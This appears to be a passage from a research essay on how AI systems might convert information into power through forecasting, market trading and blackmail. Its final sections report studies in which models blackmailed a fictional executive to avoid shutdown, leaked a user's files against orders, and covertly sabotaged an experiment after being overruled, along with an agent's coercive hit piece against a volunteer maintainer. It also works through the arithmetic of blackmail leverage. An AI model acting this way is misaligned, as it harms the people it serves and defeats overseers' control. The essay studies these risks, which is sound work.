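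*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Across a large set of studies, twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they were meant to copy, and the twins were only a little more accurate than the same model with no personal information. A twin can be accurate overall even if its answers correlate weakly with the person's. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes is right 90% of the time but can't predict who will answer no. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) also reports that giving models richer descriptions of people fails to make them faithful to individuals. For now, twins are fairly good at predicting what people usually think but poor at predicting how a particular person differs.

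### Scoring forecasts of public events

Forecasts of public events are usually given as probabilities, so judging them requires many forecasts and a scoring rule. The most common rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

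Under this rule, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% would give 0.30, and saying 50% would give 0.25.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses this rule to compare AI systems with people. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms and half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. It adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index where perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. Harford (2026) gives the scores as they stood in the autumn in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 68.9. The best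 AI system scored 68.8, members of the public 62.8 and ordinary language models just over 61. Even the best scores are far from perfect foresight. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

AI caught up quickly. When Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger described an update to the benchmark in *How well can large language models predict the future?* in October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every model. A survey published in February 2026 found that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median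 forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which tend to call for more judgment.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer questions since. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although trials have found that forecasters do better in teams. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts 39 people in the exercise and finds that only 57 of their questions from prediction platforms have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that the statistical adjustment linking the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time.

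Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for each question from a prediction platform, and the price is itself a forecast by the people who trade there. Dominus compared how the benchmark's own test models did with and without it. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time, and with it they scored 68.1. Those models are simpler than the leading systems, which search for news and combine several models, so the leaders may depend on the price much less. Still, a good score on these questions can come from reading what other forecasters think. (Whether anyone on the leaderboard reliably beats the price is a separate and harder test.)

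Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports a superforecaster's objection that, if enough AI systems entered, one would eventually pass the human mark by luck. This objection is stronger against a single winner than against several companies' systems reaching the same level within a few months.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. The forecasting platform Metaculus offers a better comparison, because its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. The table gives the average score per question of a team of bots against a team of professionals. A negative number means the professionals did better.

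| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap between the professionals and the bots is far too small to rule out chance. But four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth places in September 2026 in a separate Metaculus contest open to anyone.

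Good Judgment is therefore right that ForecastBench alone can't establish parity, but the Metaculus results make its objection matter much less. On yes-or-no questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people.

A system with an aim would sometimes need to answer different questions from these, because to choose an action it has to know what would happen if it took each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls such conditional forecasts a weak point. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the article, they did significantly worse on these forecasts than on ordinary questions, and experts there still thought in late 2026 that the systems trailed superforecasters.

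Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If a party is likely to win an election only when the economy is already failing, a bad economy will tend to follow its victories, whether or not the party makes it worse. A system that mistook this correlation for causation could act on an accurate forecast and produce the opposite of the intended result.

### Whether forecasting has a low ceiling

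If superforecasters are already close to the best that anyone can do, AI systems will never get far ahead of them and will gain little extra power from better foresight. The argument starts from the fact that better data or methods would remove some forecasting errors but not others. Statisticians call the second kind irreducible error, because even the best possible forecaster with the same information would make it. For example, a file on a nine-year-old can't include the car accident that will keep the child out of school at twelve.

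Chaos makes the problem worse, because in a chaotic system tiny differences at the start grow until they change the whole outcome. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather ten times more precisely would extend equally good forecasts by only about a week, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely would extend them by about 20 days. Edward Lorenz, who discovered this behaviour in a simple model of the atmosphere, argued in 1969 that the real limit is stricter, because errors at small scales grow faster. A reader of Astral Codex Ten makes the same argument about AI forecasters, saying that without perfect information about the starting conditions, no amount of intelligence would let them predict a chaotic system far ahead, so people and machines may face the same limit.

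The Dutch birth study is unusual because it estimated how accurate such predictions could be. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which the forecaster knows everyone's age, partnership and intentions, and only chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception remains. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of births a model finds with the share of its predicted births that occur, and which is 1 for perfect predictions. The estimated maximum was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception, and at least 0.88 for the registers. The best survey model reached 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. The true maximums are probably lower, since the simulation left out chance events such as break-ups and lost jobs. On these estimates, chance in reproduction accounts for only part of the error, and the rest could come from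 missing data, weak methods or other kinds of chance.

Nobody has a similar estimate for public events. The 2026 results show that AI systems have risen to the level of the best human forecasters. This could mean that both have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or that AI is passing through the human level on its way up, and two close seasons on Metaculus aren't enough to show which. A clear AI lead on the same questions over several seasons would be good evidence that superforecasters had not reached the limit. The closest result so far comes from ForecastBench's data-based questions, where 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results in July, but that comparison still relies on human scores from 2024.

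There are reasons to expect AI to improve further. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says that AI systems still fail to open some web pages and are sometimes overconfident, and that at least some of these faults should be easy to fix. More skilled forecasters can also see further ahead. Research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably from 300 days away as ordinary forecasters could from 60.

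A low ceiling on accuracy would not limit how many forecasts a system can make. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a week of its author's research would take an AI agent half an hour. A team of superforecasters can follow a few dozen questions closely, while an AI system with the same accuracy could follow thousands, including many that no person would think worth the time. Chaos may keep the system from predicting the next election better than the best human forecasters, but it could still be the only forecaster tracking a small supplier's unpaid bills.

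Forecasters' usual methods also may not work in every field. Astral Codex Ten notes that both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would by the end of the year solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, at 5%. AI did solve one. That miss alone is weak evidence, but repeated underestimates suggest that past rates of progress are a poor guide in this field.

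### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts, because people may act on it. If a navigation app predicts a traffic jam and enough drivers take another road, the jam may never form. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction. Publishing such a forecast is therefore an intervention, even if the forecaster only meant to describe what was coming.

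Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if nobody expects it to fail. When a trusted forecaster publishes a higher figure, some customers withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. If each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.8 points to the real chance, a forecast of f produces a chance of 0.1 + 0.8f.

| Published chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
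|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A forecast of 10% would have been accurate if kept private, but publishing it raises the event's probability to 18%. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate once published, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Yet it has the worst Brier score in the table, since events with even odds are the hardest to predict. Forecasts of 0% and 100% score best because publishing them results in probabilities of 10% and 90%, which make the outcome easier to predict.

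The Brier score therefore stops rewarding honesty once the forecast affects the outcome. A system that aimed only to maximize its score would do equally well by calming the customers or by frightening them, and a system with any other reason to make the bank fail could frighten them without lowering its score. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz making a similar point about individuals, that nobody can be certain where a person will be tomorrow without forcing them to be there.

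In 2022, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed measuring performative power, their term for how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithms' predictions and recommendations. In the bank example, changing the published figure from 0% to 100% raises the chance of failure by 80 percentage points. The forecaster needs only a way to publish its forecast and customers who believe it, not access to the bank's accounts. If the customers ignored the forecast, the chance of failure would stay at 10% whatever figure was published.

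Customers usually decide whom to believe by looking at past forecasts, but this would give them little protection here. A forecaster that announced that a hundred such banks were certain to fail could expect about ninety to fail. Nobody could tell from its record alone whether it had foreseen those failures or caused them.

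## Markets: turning foresight into money

A forecaster can profit from an event without influencing it. One that knows before other people that a share price will rise can buy now and sell later, and nobody has to believe the forecast or even hear it. Trading therefore seems to require less of other people than blackmail or persuasion does.

### What a trade needs

At 5:18 on the morning of 24 October 2018, hackers working with Vladislav Klyushin, a Moscow businessman, copied Tesla's unpublished quarterly results from a company that prepares financial filings for clients. Klyushin bought Tesla shares later that morning. Tesla announced the results after the market closed, and the group immediately sold at a large profit, according to the trial judge's ruling, *Memorandum and Order* (Saris, 2023).

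Besides the file, Klyushin needed money to buy the shares, a brokerage account, authority to place orders through it, people willing to sell, and a few hours before everyone else learned the results. An AI system that had read the same file would need all of these too. Sellers are easy to find for a company as big as Tesla, and a system that reads quickly has more time to trade, but reading the file doesn't give it an account or the authority to use one.

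An order to buy shares moves money, so permission to place one is a form of write access. A system without that permission needs a person to trade for it. That may be only a small obstacle if the knowledge is valuable and traders are eager to act on it.

### Tomorrow's front page

In November 2023, the investment firm Elm Wealth tested how much people could earn from early news. *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) reports that the firm gave 118 young adults trained in finance $50 each and showed them 15 front pages of the Wall Street Journal, one from each year between 2008 and 2022, with market prices blacked out. They could bet on US shares and 30-year government bonds at prices from about 36 hours before the paper came out, and could borrow to take positions of up to 50 times their money.

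The players predicted the direction of prices correctly on 51.5% of their trades and gained 3.2% on average, which is statistically no different from breaking even. Sixteen per cent went bust. They were right about bonds 56% of the time and about shares only 48% of the time, but they bet more often on shares. On about 30% of the days they traded, they took positions worth more than 20 times their money, so a small move in the wrong direction could ruin them.

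Someone who knows the news early may still mispredict prices, because prices respond to the gap between the news and what traders already expected. A report of strong job growth can push shares down if traders had expected even more jobs, or if they now expect higher interest rates.

Elm Wealth also invited five veteran traders, including the founder of a large hedge fund. They were right about 63% of the time, skipped about a third of the possible bets, and bet heavily when they felt confident. Their average gain was 130% and their median gain was 60%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the younger players' winnings were capped at $100, a limit that one in five of them reached, while one veteran finished with 5.6 times the starting amount. Five hand-picked people are also a very small sample, but their results suggest that the same front page is worth much more to someone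 who can interpret it and judge how much to stake.

### From accuracy to wealth

A simple model shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose a bettor wins each bet with probability p, and that bets are at even odds, so a winning dollar earns another dollar and a losing one is gone. If the bettor always stakes a fraction f of their money, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. On a logarithmic scale, their wealth grows with each bet by an average of

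p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

For repeated even-money bets, a bettor's long-run growth rate is highest when f = 2p − 1, where f is the fraction of their money they stake and p is their chance of winning. John Kelly of Bell Labs published this rule in 1956. Under it, the stake rises from nothing for someone who wins half the time to everything for someone who always wins.

| Bets won | Fraction staked each time | Typical wealth after 100 bets, as a multiple of the start |
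|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | 3% | 1.05 |
| 55% | 10% | 1.65 |
| 63% | 26% | 30 |
| 68% | 36% | 756 |

A bettor with no money to stake ends with nothing in every row. But a small stake can grow large if the bettor is accurate and can keep finding even-odds bets. At 63% accuracy, $50 typically becomes about $1,500 after 100 bets and $1.4 million after 300. The need for starting capital is therefore a weaker barrier than the need for an account.

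An overconfident bettor who wins 51.5% of the time but bets as if they won 63%, staking 26% of their money each time, would typically lose about 93% of it over 100 bets. Many of Elm Wealth's younger players made the same kind of mistake.

Kelly also found that a bettor's best growth rate depends on how much information they have. A tip that is right 63% of the time carries about 0.049 bits about the result of an even-odds bet, so a hundred such tips carry about 4.93 bits. Each bit doubles the bettor's money if they make full use of it, and 2 to the power of 4.93 is about 30, the figure in the table. This is the same mutual information that appears in the Touchette–Lloyd bound, and here too it helps only if it affects what the bettor does.

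Real markets are much less profitable than the model. At 51.5% accuracy, the expected profit is three cents for each dollar staked, so a fee of three cents per dollar would cancel it. A bettor who keeps winning also finds fewer people willing to bet against them at the same odds.

### Trading on stolen results

Klyushin's group had both stolen earnings results and the brokerage accounts to trade on them. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, reports in *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison* that the group made close to $100 million in profit on investments of about $9 million by trading around earnings announcements from January 2018 to September 2020. The broader stock market returned just over 25% in that period. The group lost close to $10 million on its other trades. It had money and brokerage accounts in both cases, so the stolen results are the most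 likely reason for the difference.

Even so, the group was often wrong. According to the U.S. government's *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States* (2023), it had a 68% success rate on trades in one filing agent's clients, although it had nearly always downloaded information from that agent before trading. In September 2019, it put $17.3 million into a trade around CrowdStrike's results and lost $3.4 million. After the two hacked filing agents shut the group out, it rarely traded on earnings and usually lost money when it did.

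In Kelly's model, a bettor who wins 68% of the time multiplies their wealth by 756 in 100 bets. Klyushin's group placed trades around the time of more than 2,000 announcements and made about eleven times what it had invested. Its return was lower partly because a correct bet on a share usually earns a few per cent, rather than the 100% in Kelly's model, and partly because large orders move the price against the buyer.

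In an earlier scheme, hackers stole information and passed it to others to trade on. Between 2010 and 2015, they broke into the three largest newswires, which distribute corporate press releases, and took earnings announcements hours before publication. The US market regulator alleged that two Ukrainian hackers passed announcements to traders in several countries, who made more than $100 million (SEC, 2015). On 1 May 2013, traders started betting against one company ten minutes after it sent bad news to a newswire. The newswire published the news 26 minutes later, and the traders made $511,000.

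Much like a reporting system, the hackers could read the announcements but relied on other people to trade. Those people don't seem to have been hard to find. The hackers allegedly made a recruitment video to show what they could steal, and *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) reports that more than 100 traders used a black-market website where the hackers sold earnings news. Many traders used personal accounts at ordinary brokers.

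This is a problem for the view that human intermediaries keep information from becoming power. A trader could refuse a stolen tip, but the potential profit is large, and another trader can take the tip instead. The profit goes first to the trader, though, who may not share it. Some of the traders gave the hackers access to their brokerage accounts so the hackers could check that they were getting their cut.

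According to *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2026), the traders kept about half of the profits, and the hackers and middlemen split the rest. Klyushin's investors, who provided money but no information, gave him 50% to 60% of their profits. In both schemes, access to secrets was worth roughly half of the profits. An AI system without a trading account might make a similar deal. It could stop sending tips to a trader who refused to pay, though it couldn't sue.

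### How trades give the trader away

Trading on a secret also reveals part of it. Akey and colleagues found that when the hackers had access to a newswire, about 15% of the surprise in a company's earnings reached its share price before the announcement. Professional traders seem to have noticed the unusual orders and traded in the same direction. Firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, which made trading more expensive for everyone, including the people with the stolen news.

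Investigators can spot the pattern too. The SEC developed algorithms to flag suspicious trades made before announcements, then found that many of the account owners were relatives or friends. The arrest of one of the hackers in Mexico also helped. In Klyushin's case, the two hacked agents had handled more than 97% of the announcements his group traded around, and an expert put the odds of that happening by chance at less than one in a trillion.

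Detection was slow, though. When Saxo Bank questioned Klyushin about his profits in May 2019, he credited an app that his company had built, and his group kept trading for more than a year. Swiss police arrested him in March 2021, and an American court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2023, but his four alleged partners were still at large. Court records leave out anyone who was never caught, so they can't show how often such schemes fail.

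Some people trade on secrets they are allowed to read. Justin Chen reviewed draft filings in his job at a securities filing company. In July 2026, a court sentenced him to 27 months in prison for conspiring to trade on news about 13 companies and ordered him to forfeit $1.8 million, according to Willkie's *Former securities filing employee sentenced to 27 months in prison* (2026). An AI system asked to check the same drafts would have the same information as Chen and would lack only his ability to trade.

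### Bets on a military secret

People who know a company's secrets can profit by trading its stock. Prediction markets let people profit from many other secrets, because they sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if a particular event happens. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Prosecutors say Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid, had bet on it.

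Van Dyke allegedly opened an account on the prediction market Polymarket on 26 December 2025. Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, he placed 13 bets worth about $33,000 over the following week and profited by about $410,000. After journalists reported unusual bets, he allegedly asked Polymarket to close his account, claiming he had lost access to the email address linked to it.

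Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. In October, the judge refused to dismiss the case, which Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) describes as the first insider-trading indictment involving prediction markets. The trial is due to begin on 7 December 2026. The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reports that prosecutors expect him to argue that such bets were common among military personnel.

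If the allegations are true, Van Dyke made about twelve times his stake in a week, a better return than Klyushin's group achieved in nearly three years, but he made far less in total. A market on an unlikely event offers long odds, but winnings are limited to what other people are willing to bet against it. Van Dyke also took part in the raid, but anyone who could read the plan and open an account could have made the same bets.

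He may not have been the only one. *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (Gillison, 2026) reports an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group. Other traders copied the suspicious bets, and the group warned that foreign adversaries could use such signals. Placing an order can therefore be an output channel, because anyone watching the market may learn something from it.

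### Forecasting against the market price

An AI forecaster that reads only public information competes with traders who can read it too. It can make money only if its forecasts reflect something that the price doesn't. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 80 cents, a forecaster that correctly puts the chance at 80% can't expect to profit by buying it or betting against it.

In August 2026, Dominus checked whether any entry on the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench could beat the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after adjusting for the chance that, among so many entries, some would look good by luck. Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

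The main test used the price on the day forecasts were due, although the analysis describes it as the price entrants were shown, which was ten days older and less accurate. About a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard scored above Dominus's estimate for copying the older price, though some may have been lucky. The newer price is the right comparison for a would-be trader, who can't buy at a price from ten days ago.

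The correction for luck was also strict enough to hide a small but real advantage. If Cassi's system were no better than the market, it would do this well only about 0.4% of the time. Dominus argues that this figure needs no correction, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out the system before the analysis. But the institute had noticed the system because it ranked high on the same leaderboard, so luck may have influenced that choice too. The analysis shows that no entrant has reliably beaten the market, but it doesn't rule out that one could.

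A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money if it makes different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets. The system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. A weighted average of about two-thirds market price and one-third AI forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone.

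Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and the AI system puts the chance of the event at 75%. The weighted average of the two is 65%. If that is right, the system has overestimated the chance by ten percentage points, but buying the contract still earns an expected five cents before fees.

Bridgewater's researchers measured accuracy but reported no trading profits. They also tested the system on markets whose outcomes nobody yet knew. On the 64 that had settled by late August 2025, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but the sample was too small to show a real difference. In July 2026, the Financial Times found that AI matched the market on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, though according to the system's output, it relied partly on tools that track market prices.

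Few public tests have had AI systems trade with real money. In the autumn of 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two and a half weeks, two models were up, the best by about 22%, and four were down, the worst by more than 60%. Results over such a short period reflect luck and risk-taking more than foresight, and the models are now a year out of date. Successful systems may also be missing from the public record, since a firm that owned one would have good reason to keep it secret.

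In theory, public information should yield some profit. In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody would earn anything by doing research, so nobody would do it. Prices must therefore leave enough profit to cover the cost of research. AI makes research much cheaper, so it could profit from small markets that human analysts ignore. But small markets offer little profit, and as more traders use similar systems, prices will come to reflect the information those systems can find.

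Access to the right private records probably matters more for making money than skill at forecasting. The largest documented gains so far have come from private information. An AI system with only public data would have to forecast better than the people and machines in the market, but it wouldn't need to if it could read unpublished earnings.

### What the money can buy

Money can buy computing power, data and services, and pay people to do what a system can't do itself. But a system that has made a profit can't necessarily spend it. Some brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges let customers authorise a program to trade but not to withdraw money, so the profit stays in the customer's account. But anyone who holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it without a bank's approval, so a system with the key could spend the money too, however it got the key.

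Authorities can also take money away or stop people from using it. In the newswire case, the SEC obtained a court order freezing assets on the day it filed its complaint, before the defendants knew of the charges. Klyushin had made more than $30 million and, according to the U.S. government, still had nearly all of it while he was in jail awaiting sentencing.

Wealth lets its owner do many things and gives them power over people who will accept payment. It gives much less power over someone who refuses it, such as an official who turns down a bribe. To influence that person, a system would need to know what else they want or what they fear.

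## Blackmail: turning secrets into compliance

Blackmail is a threat to disclose damaging information unless the target does what the blackmailer wants. An official who turns down a bribe may still give in to someone who threatens to reveal their affair. Simply publishing the secret may ruin the official, but it gives them no reason to cooperate.

Blackmail needs five things:

- a secret that would hurt the target if certain people learned it
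- a way to reach the target
- a credible means of telling those people
- something the target can give, such as money, a password or a delay
- a believable promise to keep quiet afterwards

Read access gives an AI system only the secret. To blackmail someone, the system also needs output channels to reach the target and to tell others, and one channel may not be enough for both. A chatbot that can message only its user could threaten to tell the user's husband, but it would have no way to contact him. Whoever sets a system's permissions can therefore weaken its threats by restricting its output channels, without limiting what it reads.

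The target also has to believe that the blackmailer would reveal the secret after a refusal. By then, revealing it gains the blackmailer nothing, uses up the secret and may help the police. Gangs that extort many companies have a reason to follow through anyway, because future victims will hear about it. A blackmailer with one secret and one target has less reason to, so the target may suspect a bluff.

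### The largest demand a target would meet

Suppose exposure would cost the target L. The chance of exposure is p(refuse) if they refuse and p(comply) if they comply. Refusing costs them p(refuse) × L on average, while complying costs p(comply) × L plus whatever the blackmailer demands. A self-interested target will therefore comply only if the demand is no larger than

L × (p(refuse) − p(comply))

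Suppose the target loses 100 if the secret comes out, and the chance of that is 0.8 if they refuse and 0.3 if they comply. The expected loss is 80 from refusing and 30 plus the demand from complying, so the target would pay up to 50. If the secret is certain to come out either way, the blackmailer has no leverage, however damaging it is, because the two chances are equal.

A blackmailer who could prove that they had destroyed the only copy would reduce the second probability to 0 and could demand 80. Such proof was sometimes possible with a photographic negative. Nobody can prove that every copy of a computer file is gone, so in this example the ability to keep copies lowers the amount the blackmailer can demand by 30.

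A blackmailer who keeps copies can also demand payment again. Suppose each payment is followed, with 50% probability, by another demand as large as the target will bear. That demand would leave the target no better off than refusing, which costs 80. If no further demand comes, the remaining risk of exposure costs 30. Complying now therefore costs an average of 55 plus the payment, so the target will pay at most 25. The blackmailer's expected total is 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ..., or 50. A single demand would also bring 50 if the target knew it was the last, so repeat demands are worth more to the blackmailer only if the target doesn't expect them.

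The limit applies to the target's loss from complying, which may be much smaller than the blackmailer's gain. Postponing a software upgrade might mean a loss of 5 for a manager and keep an AI system running for another month. If exposure would mean a loss of 100, the manager would agree if doing so lowered the chance of exposure by more than five percentage points. Daniel Ellsberg, an American strategist, similarly argued in a 1959 lecture on blackmail that a threat can work even on someone who thinks it is probably a bluff, provided the demand is small compared with the punishment.

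### The email agent at Summit Bridge

In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of AI agents deliberately choosing harmful actions, which it called agentic misalignment. In its first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 played Alex, an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. Alex's instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. It could read all of the company's email and send messages without anyone's approval.

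In the emails, Alex found that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, was about to replace it with a system with more global aims. It also read a message from a woman who had found Kyle's tie under her bed, and it inferred that he was having an affair. Alex listed its options, including doing nothing, telling Kyle's wife and asking Kyle for a discussion. It then wrote to him, hinting at what it knew and urging him to talk before he did anything irreversible. In another version, Claude Opus 4 openly threatened to tell Kyle's wife and the board unless he cancelled the shutdown.

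Anthropic then gave a text version of the scenario to 16 models, 100 times each. In one condition the replacement had goals opposed to Alex's, and in another it shared Alex's goals but performed better. The table gives the blackmail rates for some of the models.

| Model | Replacement with opposing goals | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
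| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues from this contrast in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) that the behaviour was purposeful, whether or not the models experienced anything. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

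The scenario pushed models towards blackmail. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the rest of the board could not be reached, and the emails about the affair appeared close to those about the shutdown. Anthropic had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave. The high rates therefore show what models did when they had few alternatives and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would try blackmail.

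Models may also have suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being evaluated. The model's stated conclusion may not reflect what drove its choice, but the gap makes it hard to dismiss the results as role-play.

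The study measured how often models made threats, but it couldn't show whether a real person would give in, because Kyle was fictional. That is its most important limit for the dispute over information and power. Alex could read emails and send messages, but it needed Kyle to cancel its shutdown. A real executive might have cut off its email at once. Alex also had to carry out its threat before the shutdown. If Kyle gave in, Alex would still have the emails the next time he wanted to replace it.

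In a few runs, models skipped the threat. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to Kyle's wife, posing as an automated security system, in the hope that a personal crisis would distract him. Gemini 2.5 Flash once told every employee about the affair to discredit him. Both plans depended on how other people would react, rather than on Kyle's consent.

### How the models of 2026 behave

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning that none of them blackmailed Kyle. A longer technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the earlier blackmail largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and rarely involved an AI using tools.

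To reduce such misbehaviour, researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, one of which was blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

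However, a model can do well on the test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

Evidence on other companies' models is thinner. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested four models (two Claude models, one OpenAI model and one xAI model) on the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. None of the 48 runs ended in a harmful act. But only 24 involved blackmail, and at least half of these hit a length limit before the model stated its final decision, although its reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail. Cooper and Velásquez suspect that developers now train models to refuse these well-known scenarios, so harder and less public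 tests would be more informative.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had quietly paid himself $35,000. In some runs it helped him hide the payment. In another, it told the company's lawyer what it had found and warned the investors, even though Marcus had told it to stop. It never offered to keep quiet in return for anything. Many people would approve of its aim, but it used private files against its own user, with only read access and a way to send messages.

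In another simulation, the agent had write access. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI company, and the project's leader overruled it and restricted where it could post. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it reasoned that people would restart a cancelled job, so it secretly replaced a file to make the experiment do nothing. Because it could edit the file itself, it didn't need to pressure anyone into complying. The model intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. The scenario gave it no scandal to exploit, so the results don't show that models prefer sabotage to blackmail.

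### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In his account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Shambaugh says he rejected the agent's code change because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then published an angry article about him.

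Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, notes that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the article, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh didn't accept the code, and the agent later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. Longterm Wiki reports that they didn't explain why they had left it running for six days after the article appeared. Outsiders can't easily check how much that person had steered the agent.

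Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into changing his decision. The agent had no secret to withhold and published its attack straight away, so the attempt wasn't blackmail in the strict sense. After publication, Shambaugh had little to gain by giving in.

### What stolen files are worth

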